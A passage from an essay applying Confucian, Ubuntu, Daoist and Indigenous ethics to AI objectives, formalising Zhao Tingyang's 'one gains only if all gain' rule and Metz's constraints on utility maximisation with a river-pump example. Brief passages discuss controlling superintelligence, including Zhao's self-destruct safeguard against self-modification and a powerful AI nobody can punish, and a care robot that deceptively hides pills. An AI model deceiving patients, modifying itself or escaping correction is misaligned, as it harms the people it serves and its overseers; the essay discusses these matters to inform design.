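D'Ambrosio reads Li Zehou's slogan, "harmony is higher than justice", to mean that harmony can develop only on a foundation of justice, not that people's rights may be overridden for the sake of peace. Chenyang Li's claim that harmony at higher levels may require "sacrifice at lower levels" shows why that foundation is needed. The philosopher Erin Cline maintains that if a majority keeps the peace by sacrificing one person's well-being, the result is not really harmonious. A designer who wanted to follow Cline would have to specify what the system may never take from anyone before having it balance anything.

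Remonstrance, the other Confucian answer to hierarchy, obliges subordinates to speak up. For people, it has a serious weakness, because the ruler still decides after the minister has objected, and the Japanese nurses show how easily rank can keep subordinates from objecting at all.

Objecting openly and then leaving the decision to a person may be about right for a machine. It would fit Bell and Wang's view that AI should remain below humans in the hierarchy. If a patient refused her medicine, a robot that behaved this way would explain the risk, perhaps more than once, but would not hide the pill in her food or pretend to agree with her. It would still depend on the hospital not to disable its ability to object.

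## Can "one gains only if all gain" serve as a decision rule?

The Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang has proposed the rule that one party improves if and only if all the others improve. In the river example, this rule gives the AI system a way to choose between plans Q and R, which the idea of harmony does not provide. Plan Q fails because it leaves the neighbour at 4, and plan R passes because it raises both farms from 4 to 6.

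Zhao, who works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote the rule for nations as part of his theory of *tianxia* (天下, "all under heaven"), an old Chinese term for the whole world. In *A Political Philosophy of World* (2008), he traces the idea to the Zhou, a tribe of fewer than 70,000 people who overthrew the much larger Shang about 3,000 years ago. The Zhou then had to lead around a thousand other tribes, some stronger than their own, and could not do it by force. In his account, Chinese politics therefore began with the problem of the world, while Greek politics began with the city-state. Zhao wants to renew the idea as a world system above today's nation-states.

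In *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy*, an interview by Hanafi (2024), Zhao based the new system on three concepts. "Internalization of the world" means that every nation belongs to one shared system, so nobody can shift burdens onto outsiders. Relational rationality puts reducing mutual hostility before maximising one's exclusive interest. The third concept, which he calls Confucian improvement, is the rule that one gains only if all gain.

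Zhao did not offer any of these as an objective for software, so applying them to the pumps goes beyond what he claims. Internalisation, the easiest to apply, would mean counting everyone the pumps affect, starting with the neighbour left out of plan P. If plan R dries up the well of a village downstream, R fails too. Someone has to list the affected parties before applying the rule.

### From a saying to a formula

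Zhao builds the rule on a saying in the sixth chapter of the *Analects*, 己欲立而立人,己欲达而达人. A common reading is that a humane person who wants to be established also establishes others, and one who wants to succeed also helps others succeed. In Zhao's version, given in Zhao and Debray's *Tianxia*, a person is established "if and only if he lets others be established".

Zhao added the "if and only if". The Chinese connective, *er* (而), means something like "and" or "and so", and Confucius seems to be describing what a good person does whether or not anyone returns the favour. Zhao defends his wording as the more accurate translation, although in 2008 he called the principle an improved version of the Confucian one.

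To state the rule formally, let $s_i$ be party $i$'s score now and $u_i$ its score after a change. A change is a Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if

$$u_i \ge s_i \text{ for every } i, \text{ and } u_i > s_i \text{ for at least one } i$$

It is a Confucian improvement if

$$u_i > s_i \text{ for every } i$$

| Plan | First farm's change | Second farm's change | Pareto improvement? | Confucian improvement? |
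|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | +3 | −7 | No | No |
| P | +6 | −2 | No | No |
| Q | +5 | 0 | Yes | No |
| R | +2 | +2 | Yes | Yes |

The second formula is stricter than Zhao's wording. "One improves if and only if all others improve" is true when everybody gains, but also when nobody does. A system that left both farms at 4 would satisfy it, and so would one that flooded them both. In 2008 Zhao added that one party loses if and only if the other loses, but flooding both farms meets that condition too. He describes the rule as improvement for everyone, so he surely means the stricter formula.

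The literal version makes more sense as a description of an institution. Zhao wanted to design games in which each player helps itself most by helping the other. Suppose the scores are money, and the two farms sign a contract to pool their earnings and split them equally. Plan N then gives each farm 2, P and R give each 6, and Q gives each 6.5. The farms now gain or lose together under every plan. A pump system that maximised only the first farm's payoff would choose Q, which would also leave the neighbour better off than R would.

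Here the contract alone ensures that one gains only if all gain, and the software's objective is as selfish as before. This is probably the best use of Zhao's idea, but it requires gains that people can share out, and two patients cannot share out their health.

### Pareto, Nash and Confucius

Economists use the term "strict Pareto dominance" for a change that makes everybody better off. Confucian improvement is the same test when applied to a single change. Zhao's claim that his rule is better than Pareto's therefore applies only to the weaker version of Pareto's rule, which allows Q.

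The mathematician John Nash reached R by a different route. In 1950 he considered two parties who must agree on an outcome and who fall back on some known result if they can't. Among the outcomes that leave neither worse off, his solution picks the one with the largest product of gains:

$$(u_1 - s_1)(u_2 - s_2)$$

The product is 5 × 0 = 0 for Q and 2 × 2 = 4 for R, so R ranks higher. The farms' scores don't need a common scale, because multiplying one farm's scores by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the order unchanged.

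Unlike Zhao's rule, the Nash product can also rank changes that help everyone. Suppose the system finds two more plans, one giving the farms 7 and 5 and the other 12 and 5. Both are Confucian improvements, as R is, so Zhao's rule can't rank the three. The Nash products are 3 for the first new plan and 8 for the second, so the second now ranks above R. Maximising the smallest gain still selects R, and would better suit anyone who liked R because it treats the farms equally. A designer who adopts Zhao's rule therefore needs a second rule like these, and has to make a judgement about fairness to choose between them, because "everyone gains" doesn't settle it.

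Little in the formula seems distinctively Confucian, though Zhao says he named it to honour Confucius's contribution to the theory of harmony. In *儒家政治的伦理学转向* (*The Ethical Turning of Confucian Politics*), he criticises Confucians for absorbing politics into ethics and argues that two of their main methods, extending family love outwards and leading by example, fail.

Zhao's reason for the rule is more recognisably Chinese than the rule itself. He holds that relations make things what they are, so nobody exists before coexisting with others. An economist would treat the two farms' gains as separate numbers that happen to rise together. Zhao and the economist would still both approve R and reject Q under the strict test, so this philosophical difference doesn't change the decision, though relational rationality might.

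### Hostility first, interest second

Relational rationality can be written as a ranked rule. Let $H(a)$ be the mutual hostility that plan $a$ would produce, and $u_1(a)$ the first farm's score. Plan $a$ is better than plan $b$ if

$$H(a) < H(b), \text{ or } H(a) = H(b) \text{ and } u_1(a) > u_1(b)$$

Zhao does not say how to measure $H$. Diplomats may recognise hostility without a formula, but a pump controller needs one, and its choice depends on which formula it uses. If hostility means making the neighbour worse off than it is now, Q and R both produce none, so the first farm's interest breaks the tie and the system picks Q. If hostility grows with the gap between the farms, the system picks R, since its gap is 0 and Q's is 5.

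Taken strictly, the ranking also means that no gain, however large, can justify the slightest increase in hostility. This rewards threats, because the system would give in to keep the peace whenever a neighbour threatened to cut the pipes. A designer could count the threat itself as hostility, but would then have to teach the system to tell a bully from a neighbour with a real grievance.

Zhao may not intend so strict a rule. In a discussion of his theory at the Free University of Berlin in November 2019, recorded in *柏林论辩* (*Berlin Debates*) by Zhao, Feger and colleagues, he said that he wanted to put relational rationality alongside individual rationality, not to replace it. Elsewhere he gives relational rationality priority in politics and economics, but he has not explained how much self-interest it may override.

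Zhao defends relational rationality with what he calls an imitation test, described in *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us from Global Chaos?*. In this test, players copy any strategy that works. A hostile strategy stops working once everyone has copied it, because players then suffer the harm they used to inflict. A strategy that puts coexistence first keeps working after everyone copies it, so Zhao concludes that it is evolutionarily stable.

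The prisoner's dilemma shows that passing the imitation test does not make a strategy stable. Silence passes, because the prisoners do better if both stay silent than if both confess. But a stable strategy must also withstand a newcomer who acts differently, and a lone confessor does best of all. Silence becomes stable only under further conditions, for instance if the same players meet repeatedly and can punish each other. Zhao expects retaliation, so his argument is about repeated dealings between parties who can hurt one another.

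Walter Pfannkuche, one of the philosophers in Berlin, thought that ordinary self-interest already covered such cases. He cited David Gauthier's argument that rational people will restrain themselves and keep agreements, because others would shut them out of future cooperation if they didn't. He asked what relational rationality can do that individual rationality can't. Zhao replied that self-interest gives 1 + 1 = 2 at best, while a good relationship can give 1 + 1 = 3. His examples were Chinese villagers who built each other's houses and brought in each other's crops without keeping accounts. He is right that trust saves people the effort of bargaining and checking up on each other. But his reply doesn't quite answer the question, because Gauthier's cooperators could avoid at least some of that effort too.

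Stefan Gosepath raised the case of a party strong enough to dominate the others for a long time, which could rationally go on doing so without fear of retaliation. Zhao agreed, saying that morality exists only in societies where everyone is weak, and that human beings are lucky to be weak. His answer is worrying for anyone who hopes to give a very powerful AI system reasons to cooperate, because the imitation test offers no reason for restraint to a machine that nobody can punish.

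### A veto for everyone

Suppose the first farm starts with 10 and the second with 1, and the system finds a plan that would give them 9 and 5. The total rises from 11 to 14 and the poorer farm is far better off, but both Zhao's rule and Pareto's forbid the change because the first farm loses 1. The plan would pass if the poorer farm compensated the richer one by handing over 2 of its gain, leaving them with 11 and 3.

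In the debate he published with colleagues, Zhao said that his rule is better than other tests of improvement, including Kaldor–Hicks efficiency. That test approves a change if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. It would allow the move to 9 and 5, and also plan P, in which the first farm gains 6 at the neighbour's expense, so Zhao has good reason to reject it. But his own rule rules out P only by protecting whatever each party already has.

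Pfannkuche observed that even slavery allows Pareto improvements. It also allows Confucian improvements. If a slave owner provides better food and the slaves work harder in return, everyone gains, so the rule allows the change. It doesn't allow abolition, because the owner loses. Zhao conceded that his rule does not guarantee a just or equal society, and said nobody should expect so much of it. He also thinks people today ask too much of equality.

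Luise Müller, another participant, asked what baseline defines a gain, what makes the terms of cooperation fair, and what would keep the arrangement stable. Zhao doubted that altruism was common enough to rely on, distrusted both political authority and mass democracy, and admitted that he had no practical strategy. An engineer, however, has to choose a value for $s_i$, and in doing so decides whether to treat the slave owner as entitled to his present wealth.

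Zhao's rule also gives more people a veto than Pareto's, because it lets people block a change if they would gain nothing, not only if they would lose. A hospital could not adapt its AI assistant for deaf patients, because hearing patients would gain nothing. With a million users, almost any update would leave somebody no better off. In *作为一种分配正义原则的帕累托改进* (2015) (*Pareto Improvement as a Principle of Distributive Justice*), the economist Yao Yang defends the ordinary Pareto improvement as a practical principle for gradual reform, because it advances one or more values without damaging the others. Requiring everything to improve at once would give up that advantage.

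Zhao's example of the villagers suggests a way round the problem, which is to apply the rule to a whole practice instead of a single act. A man who spends a day on his neighbour's roof loses a day's work, so that act alone is not a Confucian improvement, but over ten years everybody gets a roof. The rule could also apply to a package of changes. For example, the hospital could adapt its assistant for deaf patients and shorten waiting times for everyone else. But somebody must then decide what goes into the package and how long people should wait for their share, and almost anything can pass if the package is big enough and the wait is long enough.

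As a filter, the rule has the practical advantage of needing very little information. Each party only has to tell the system whether they prefer the change to the present situation. An assistant acting for several parties could carry out the plans they all want and refer the rest to humans. That would be slow, but it might suit decisions that are hard to reverse.

### Zhao on AI and "smart democracy"

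Zhao's writing on AI is mostly about danger. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* summarises an essay in which Zhao treats superintelligence as a threat to human existence. Zhao's conditions for safety include boundless energy, so that people and machines need not compete for it, and a kind of bomb inside an AI system that destroys the system if it tries to modify its own program. The first condition would remove a win-lose contest, and the second is a precaution in case one happens anyway. Neither relies on the machine to follow Confucian improvement.

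Zhao's political answer is tianxia. According to *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou's review of Zhao's 2022 book on AI, Zhao believes that only a tianxia system can manage the risks of technology, because it could use global authority to limit dangerous activities. The book's English edition is *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities When AI Speaks Its Mind* (2027).

Zhao (2019) argued that AI would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values, because all hostility is based on human desires and values. This complicates any attempt to use his philosophy to build human values into a machine.

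Zhao is more hopeful about AI in government. He described to Hanafi a "smart democracy" in which each person has two votes, one for and one against. If 51% vote for option A and 31% against it, its net support is 20%, so it loses to option B, which has 41% for and 11% against, a net of 30%. The vote shows what the public finds desirable, and a committee of scientists then approves or rejects the result based on whether it is feasible. Zhao thinks super AI might in future work alongside human minds and eventually form an "AI-human trans-subjectivity" that would be smarter and less ideological. Hanafi asked who would nominate the experts, since experts are often politically divided. Zhao suggested going by reputation, such as major scientific prizes, and admitted that there was no perfect solution.

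In Zhao's example, option B wins although 11% of people voted against it. A vote against something isn't quite the same as a loss, but the procedure lets a society act when some members expect to be worse off. So even Zhao does not use "everyone gains" as the rule for ordinary public decisions.

### Who decides that everyone has gained?

Critics of tianxia worry more about who would be in charge than about the formula. William Callahan, a scholar of international relations, argued in 2008 that Zhao's system would create a new hegemony rather than end hegemony, updating imperial China's hierarchy for the twenty-first century. The French philosopher Régis Debray thought that unity always needs a dominating force, and asked who would appoint the supreme court and what language the constitution would be in. In their exchange, Zhao disagrees, saying that "the system itself is king" and comparing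 it to Switzerland, where some citizens can't name their president.

Zhao also says he wants to strip the old theory of its hierarchy and dominant centre. In *All under Heaven*, a review of Zhao's book of the same name, the historian Zarrow (2025) accepts that Zhao is not providing cover for Chinese expansion, although he thinks some other writers on tianxia are. He objects that tianxia historically served to make empire look legitimate, and that Zhao writes almost nothing about how to reach the new system or what it would look like. E-International Relations' *Re-Worlding China* proposes keeping the relational idea but no longer treating it as the property of a nation.

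Zhao's own history of the Zhou shows how hard it would be to do without a dominating force. The Zhou king had six divisions of troops and a large state had three, so the king could lead but could not easily oppress. This also left him too weak to keep the peace when the strong states defied him, and the system eventually collapsed.

The formula can be used without accepting any of this history, but the worry about hierarchy returns when someone has to judge whether a party has gained. In Berlin, Zhao distinguished what people need from what they want, and gave the example of a teacher whose pupils don't want to learn what is good for them. Gosepath objected to this kind of assumption in Confucian thought, that the father knows best. If the first farm's system may decide what counts as a gain, the neighbour's veto is worthless. The system could choose plan Q and record an improvement for the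 neighbour by claiming that the neighbour has learned to use water sparingly.

Zhao's version of the Golden Rule would instead require the system to ask the neighbour. Under the traditional rule, people should not do to others what they would not want done to themselves. Zhao thinks this gives the person acting too much authority, and proposes that people should not do to others what those others would not want.

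## Why do some African ethicists say AI should not maximise utility?

In the river example, a pump controller that maximised utility would choose plan Q, which gives the two farms the largest total. This is not a win-lose objective, because it gives the neighbour's well-being the same weight as the owner's. Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, still argues that people should not build AI this way. In a chapter of Okyere-Manu's collection *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), he uses ideas common in African ethics to describe four kinds of case in which the largest total is the wrong choice.

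According to the University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), many writers on AI praise Ubuntu without showing how it would change a decision. Metz, however, says what a car, a weapon and a household robot should do differently.

### Persons and relationships

Ubuntu's best-known maxim, from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, is *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". The maxim uses "person" in two senses. Everyone is a person biologically, but someone becomes a person in the fuller, moral sense by treating others well, and people succeed at this to different degrees. A man who cheats his neighbours is less of a person in the moral sense, though he is still human.

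In *Relational Ethics and Partiality*, Molefe (2017) takes the maxim to mean that nobody can become a person in the moral sense alone, and that becoming one requires harmonious relationships. Desmond Tutu, the archbishop who chaired South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, called social harmony the greatest good.

Confucian harmony mainly concerns how different things adjust to one another, as the ingredients do in Yan Ying's soup. Metz's version is closer to friendship. Woodard's *Metz on the Common Good and the Relational Theory* sets out its two parts, identity and solidarity. People identify with each other if they think of themselves as "we", enjoy belonging together and coordinate their activities for each other's sake. They show solidarity if they pay attention to each other's goals, sympathise, and act out of compassion to improve each other's lives. Two neighbours who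 share the cost of a fence so that they never have to speak again are cooperating, but they don't have harmony in Metz's sense.

Metz's principle, which Mofolo quotes in *Africanity of Thaddeus Metz's Relational Moral Theory*, is that an act is right if and only if it respects individuals for their capacity to take part in friendly relationships. Respecting this capacity is different from maximising friendship. Suppose ten colleagues would become close friends by ganging up on an eleventh. If the aim were to maximise friendship, they might be right to do it. Metz's principle forbids it because they would be using the eleventh as a means to their own friendship.

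The principle sometimes permits force. In *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory*, Metz (2025) discusses a peacekeeper who shoots attackers to stop them killing a woman because of her ethnicity. The attackers have misused their own capacity for friendship, so the peacekeeper can use force against them without failing to respect that capacity. A machine that followed Metz would therefore not have to keep the peace in every case.

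### Four objections and what they would change

Metz gives several reasons why utilitarianism attracts people. It resembles everyday choices, as when someone deciding how to get to work weighs the pain and health benefits of cycling against the cost, speed and pollution of driving. It is also impartial, and most people think it unjust for officials to spend public money on their own families. Programmers have the further reason that they can write it as a formula. If a machine can estimate how each action would affect everyone's well-being, it can choose the action with the highest expected total:

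$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i w_i(a)\right]$$

Here $A$ is the set of available actions, $w_i(a)$ is person $i$'s well-being if the machine does $a$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value given the machine's information. Metz regards the machine as a tool, so he asks what its designers ought to do. He doesn't write formulas, but his objections can be written as fairly definite changes to this one.

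Many African thinkers hold that people have a dignity that others must respect. Some trace it to vital force, an invisible energy from God, and others to membership of a community. On either view, nobody may treat a person merely as a means to greater total utility. Metz imagines a self-driving car with two critically injured passengers, who will die unless the car runs over a pedestrian to reach hospital in time. A car that maximised utility would kill the pedestrian to save the two passengers, but Metz says that it must not.

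The change adds a constraint to the program, so that the machine first removes from $A$ every action that violates somebody's rights and then maximises over the rest. This constraint is hard to write. Metz accepts that a car that must hit either two pedestrians or one should apparently hit the one, so the program can't simply ban killing one person to save two. It can't ban hitting pedestrians either, because the car would then have no permitted action. One relevant difference between the cases is that this car will hit somebody whatever it does, while the pedestrian on the route to the hospital is in no danger unless the car drives into him. The constraint also needs a threshold for risk, because every car journey carries some chance of killing someone and a ban on taking that chance would rule out driving altogether.

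The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981) gives rights to whole peoples as well as individuals, including rights to resist domination and to control their natural resources. Metz imagines foreign powers enslaving a small sub-Saharan people to mine minerals for their economies. If 50 million foreigners each gained 1 unit of well-being and 100,000 enslaved people each lost 100, total well-being would rise by 40 million units, so a smart weapon that maximised utility would help put down a revolt. Metz thinks the weapon should support the revolt, regardless of the numbers.

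This change is also a constraint, since the weapon must not help one people dominate another. But a ban on enslaving individuals would give the same result, so the case doesn't show that a people has rights of its own. A better test might be a mining company whose AI bought land from one family after another, at prices they all accepted, until their people had no territory left. None of the sellers has an obvious complaint, but the people may have lost something that belonged to all of them. The constraint also has a practical problem. Most armies say they are fighting for the oppressed, and the small people in Metz's example probably wouldn't be the one programming the weapon.

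**Family first.** Suppose a household robot can save only one of two people from a fire, its owner's mother or a visitor. The mother can expect 10 more good years and the visitor 40, so the total favours the visitor. Metz thinks the robot should be hospitable to visitors but should, at least by default, save the mother. Here the change is a weight, $r_i$, for each person's relationship to the owner:

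$$\sum_i r_i \, w_i(a)$$

If the visitor's weight is 1, the mother's has to be more than 4 for the robot to save her. On an ordinary day, a weight that large would be silly, because the robot would leave the visitor standing in the rain for four minutes to spare the mother one minute. So the weight must depend on what is at stake, or the robot needs a separate rule for emergencies.

In a later article, Metz argues that the priority for family and friends applies to helping people and doesn't permit harming others, so a firm may not sell cigarettes to distant strangers to enrich its own community. Metz thinks this priority can still be strong enough to justify parents replacing their son's worn-out or embarrassingly scruffy shoes, even if a stranger abroad needs the money more urgently for a farming tool. A program that followed this view would apply the constraint against harm before any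 weights.

Metz finds it absurd that utilitarianism forbids some acts of self-sacrifice. In his example, a hungry mother has one portion of food and a hungry son, and eating it herself would produce slightly more utility. Utilitarianism forbids her to give it to him, because it counts her hunger equally even when she chooses to bear it. A program could avoid this by letting users give their own interests less weight. A parent could set a care robot to save her sick child before her, and a military commander could have a weapons system discount his own life relative to those of two soldiers.

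Only the person who would bear the loss should be able to use this permission. If a manufacturer set every mother's weight low by default, the robot would be imposing the sacrifice. The permission may also affect third parties, such as soldiers who depend on the commander. A utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences can reply that the mother's wish to feed her son belongs in the total, which may then favour feeding him. That reply works if her loss would be only slightly greater than his gain, but the conflict returns if it would be much greater.

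In the example of the two farms, a constraint against harm would remove plans N and P, because both harm the neighbour. If the owner's weight is $r$ and the neighbour's is 1, Q scores $9r + 4$ and R scores $6r + 6$, so Q wins whenever $r$ is greater than two-thirds. Giving the owner extra weight only increases Q's lead. The system picks R, the plan that helps both farms equally, only if the owner chooses to count his own gains less than two-thirds as much as his neighbour's.

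### A rule for a million cars

Metz criticises act-utilitarianism, which judges each action by its own consequences. He sets aside rule-utilitarianism, which tells people to follow the rules that would produce the most well-being, because it has had much less influence on AI. But rule-utilitarianism suits software unusually well, because a manufacturer that writes one program for a million cars is choosing a rule. If cars ran over pedestrians whenever they were carrying enough injured passengers, people would be afraid to walk in the street. A utilitarian manufacturer would therefore probably agree with Metz that cars should not do this.

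Metz anticipates part of this reply in a case he takes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. A sheriff can stop a mob from killing two innocent people only by framing and executing a third. Metz stipulates that nobody ever finds out, so the execution doesn't damage trust in the law. That assumption is fair in a thought experiment about one sheriff, but a car maker can't expect to keep the way a million cars behave secret.

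Woodard suggests a way to apply the same idea to African ethics. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye held that people should promote the common good, the goods everyone needs to live in a society, while respecting individual rights. Metz objects that this can't explain why failing to greet people is wrong, other things being equal. Woodard replies that greeting elders may be part of a valuable practice of showing respect. The practice is justified because it makes people's lives go better, but a person greets an elder to take part in it, without calculating anything.

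Metz has two objections to two-level theories of this kind. He argues that respect itself is part of the reason to greet someone, and that no such theory appears in African philosophy. Woodard defers to specialists on the history but points out that Gyekye called patterns of behaviour, as well as single acts, good because of their consequences.

Woodard offers his alternative as a possibility and doesn't claim to refute Metz. If it works, designers could keep well-being as the ultimate aim and use it to choose the constraints, weights and permissions. Metz's cases would then show only that a machine shouldn't calculate utility afresh for every decision, which is a weaker claim than his conclusion. The two approaches would give different results if the best rules for overall well-being still sacrificed somebody, as they might if enslaving a small population enriched a very large number of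 foreigners.

### Where does dignity come from?

In 2007 Metz argued that moral value lies in harmonious relationships themselves. Molefe objected that a father who sees his daughter drowning next to another child should be thinking about her, not about what would happen to their relationship if she died. Metz's newer theory largely avoids this objection by placing moral value in each individual's capacity for friendship.

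Woodard finds the newer version puzzling for a different reason. People usually value a capacity for what it produces, so it is strange to value the capacity for friendship independently of friendship. He also asks why it would be wrong to use the capacity to build a toxic relationship that makes everyone miserable, if the capacity is what matters. Metz could reply that harming people is unfriendly by his definition, but he would still have to explain why friendly uses of the capacity are better without appealing to the value of the relationships they create. By contrast, the philosopher Anthony Oyowe argues that a communitarian theory should rank community above other values, and that Metz's theory drifts towards liberalism.

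The theory also ranks individuals by moral status. Those who can both give and receive friendship have full status, while those who can only receive it, including many animals, have partial status. In his 2025 article, Metz gives partial status to people who cannot relate to others because of dementia, for example, although he ranks them above animals. He also thinks it wrong to sacrifice the urgent interests of someone with full status for those of a being with partial status. Taken literally, this means that a care robot with one ventilator should give it to a patient with full status over one with advanced dementia, so the theory's account of dignity would not protect the more vulnerable patient. Woodard imagines two individuals who would benefit equally from help, one of whom lacks the capacity to act, and sees no reason why that individual's interests should matter less.

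Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, questions Metz's method. Metz maintains that moral conclusions don't follow from claims about what exists, and he leaves African metaphysics out of his theory. Flikschuh argues that Metz does metaphysics himself when he derives people's moral status from a property they have. She asks whether he rejects only African metaphysics, and recommends approaching it as openly as Western metaphysics.

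Mofolo defends the omission as a deliberate way to make the theory defensible outside Africa. Metz argues similarly in a 2025 reply to Edwin Etieyibo, who accused him of cultural imperialism. Metz says that every long-standing tradition has insights and gaps, and that philosophers should drop, for instance, the sexism in some African writing on education and work. That is a good reason to be selective, but it doesn't explain why a capacity for friendship can be the basis of morality when vital force can't.

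These disputes weaken Metz's general theory more than they weaken his four objections. The argument about the car depends only on the premise that people have dignity, whatever its source, so programmers who trace dignity to God, reason or community could all write the same constraint.

Much of the argument against maximising utility isn't specifically African. Metz concedes that Kant's ethics also supports human rights and allows people to sacrifice their own happiness for others. He thinks Kantians may have more trouble with group rights and duties to family, since they usually explain special duties by promises or by benefits already accepted, but he leaves that question for later work. Andanda and Düwell (2024), in *Individualistic Versus Relational Ethics*, doubt his contrast between relational African ethics and individualist Western ethics, and especially his reading of Kant. The overlap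 with Kant is consistent with Metz's use of "African" for ideas that are prominent in sub-Saharan thought, even if they are also found elsewhere. He doesn't intend these ideas only for machines used in Africa, since he thinks any long-standing tradition probably has something to teach outsiders.

### From rationality to relationality

Sabelo Mhlambi's 2020 paper for Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy begins with a more basic question than Metz does, which is what the builders of AI think a person is. Its abstract, in The Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality*, traces the development of AI to the traditional Western view that being a person means being rational. According to Wright's *Research summary* (2020), Mhlambi argues that an individual can be rational alone, whereas ubuntu treats personhood as a state that people maintain by serving their community, and that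 they can lose and regain. So Mhlambi would judge an AI system by how it affects relations between people, not by how well it reasons.

He bases this judgement on three connected pillars: social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Someone who commits a crime against them becomes *akumuntu lowo*, "not a person", though only in the moral sense. Automated systems violate Ubuntu in several ways. Surveillance destroys privacy, and with it dignity. Predictive policing reduces residents to separate sets of data points, which cuts them off from their community and weakens both the residents and the community. Biased algorithms marginalise whole communities. Companies extract data and justify doing so in the name of computing, much as colonisers in southern Africa justified their actions in the name of progress.

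His remedy concerns how people build AI as much as what they build. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* (2020), he says that seeking fairness and consensus will often slow the work, and that this is fine. This directly challenges companies that race to release products, and Metz's chapter contains no similar challenge.

Western AI ethicists also raise concerns about privacy and bias. Ubuntu adds attention to harms that don't show up when each person is considered separately. For example, police software might respect every resident's legal rights and still make neighbours suspicious of one another. But engineers could easily misunderstand "relational" to mean using data about people's relationships. A bank that refuses a woman a loan because of her brother's debts uses such data, and it treats her worse than a bank that looks only at her own record.

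The idea that people can lose their personhood also needs to be used carefully. Mhlambi uses it to criticise harmful conduct, but it would be frightening if a government that scored its citizens adopted it. Metz's version of dignity is safer because it depends on people's natural capacities, not on how well they have behaved.

### Whose family comes first in a public system?

African ethicists disagree about whether people should favour their relatives, so there is no single "African view" on this for a programmer to follow. Kwasi Wiredu, a Ghanaian philosopher, defended "sympathetic impartiality", which asks people to put themselves in others' shoes. Molefe, in *African Ethics and Partiality*, argues that this doesn't fit the importance that African moral thought gives to family and ancestors.

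A robot in a family home can put the family first with few problems. Metz extends the idea to a doctor who programs a robot to nurse a patient he has treated for years. Metz thinks it would be wrong to let the robot neglect this patient whenever another doctor's patient had slightly greater needs. But if twenty doctors program their robots this way and the hospital has one free intensive-care bed, the robots will compete for it and nineteen patients will lose. Partiality here creates a win-lose contest that a single system maximising everyone's well-being would have avoided.

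In *African Moral Theory and Public Governance*, Metz rejects both strict impartiality and nepotism. His principle forbids officials to favour their families or parties, but sometimes lets them give preference to veterans and victims of state injustice, even if the general public does somewhat worse as a result. The weight given to a relationship would therefore depend on the decision-maker's role. For the intensive-care bed, the hospital should set the weights, not individual doctors, and should probably keep them equal unless it can justify an exception to the patients who would lose by it.

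## What would it mean to aim at balance or circulation rather than a maximum?

Even with Metz's constraints and weights, the machine still has a total to maximise. Some Daoist and Indigenous writers on AI object to maximising anything at all. The Daoist work centres on balance, in which opposite forces keep each other in proportion and an excess of either does harm. The Indigenous work is closer to circulation, in which people who take something give something back, so that things keep moving and don't pile up in one place. A system could achieve balance without circulation. For example, a dam operator could hold a reservoir at a perfect level all year and return nothing to the people downstream.

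### Yin, yang and unforced action

Daoists traditionally trace their tradition to Laozi, in the sixth century BCE. Its central text, the *Daodejing*, describes the Dao (the Way) as the process through which all things come into being and change. Yin and yang are the Dao's two complementary sides. Things move back and forth between them, so growth eventually turns into decline and decline into something new.

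*Wu wei* (无为), often translated as "non-action", means acting without forcing things. A sailor practises it by waiting for the tide instead of exhausting the crew by rowing against it. The *Daodejing* plainly rejects accumulation, saying that people who pursue learning add something every day, while those who pursue the Dao drop something every day, until they reach non-action and nothing is left undone.

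Qin Xie's *Alternative AI Philosophy* applies these ideas to schools and universities. Xie describes several effects of AI in education as *youwei* (有为), or forced action: AI-generated text makes knowledge more uniform, students hand over their thinking to machines, and large models use a lot of energy. Daoist self-cultivation has no shortcuts, because nobody can meditate for someone else. Xie therefore compares AI to an alchemist's furnace, which supports the work but can't replace it, and argues that knowledge should "circulate" among teacher, learner and technology.

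A designer could take a sensible default from this, such as a tutor that gives one hint and then waits. But it is hard to distinguish forced from unforced action in advance. A tutor that refuses to give the answer is also intervening, and a student who needs the answer tonight may feel forced. Xie offers no measure for deciding such cases.

In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center, writes that humans stand between heaven and earth and flourish only by following nature's laws, an idea that Song also finds in Confucianism. AI is not a natural development, so many Chinese philosophers want respect for natural ways of life to guide and sometimes suppress it. Yet Song also uses Daoism to explain why China has panicked less about AI. Daoist stories are full of immortals, so a digital being could be just one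 more creature with greater powers than ours.

Song ends by asking people to replace their "zero-sum competition mentality" and habit of maximising wealth. Song expects humane AI to come from more compassionate humans, so the essay is advice to developers and governments and doesn't specify what a system should compute.

### Giving back what one takes

*Making Kin with the Machines*, an essay by Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018), brings together Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota ideas. The four writers say they don't speak for their communities.

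Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian, writes about *pono* (correct, harmonious and balanced). In a Hawaiian story, a stillborn child named Hāloa was buried, and from his body grew *kalo* (taro), the people's main food. Hawaiians care for the plant and it feeds them, and they still avoid arguing at meals when poi (pounded taro) is on the table. Arista thinks current AI upsets *pono* because it increases the wealth and *mana* (power or prestige) of its developers alone. She also resists reducing *pono* to "a measure of one". People can judge it only by the health of the land and its people together, so it would be hard to train a system for it using a single score.

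Archer Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, asks whether AI belongs in *wahkohtowin*, the circle of kinship. When he raised the idea at a dinner with mostly Native friends from several nations, most of them opposed it, some fiercely. One wrote afterwards that AI had already been advanced as "exploitative, capitalist technology".

Suzanne Kite, who is Lakota, describes the *huŋká* ceremony for making relatives, in which the person who wants the relationship must provide gifts and a feast. She extends this reciprocity to stones, which Lakota people regard as ancestors, and so to the mines that supply the materials for computers.

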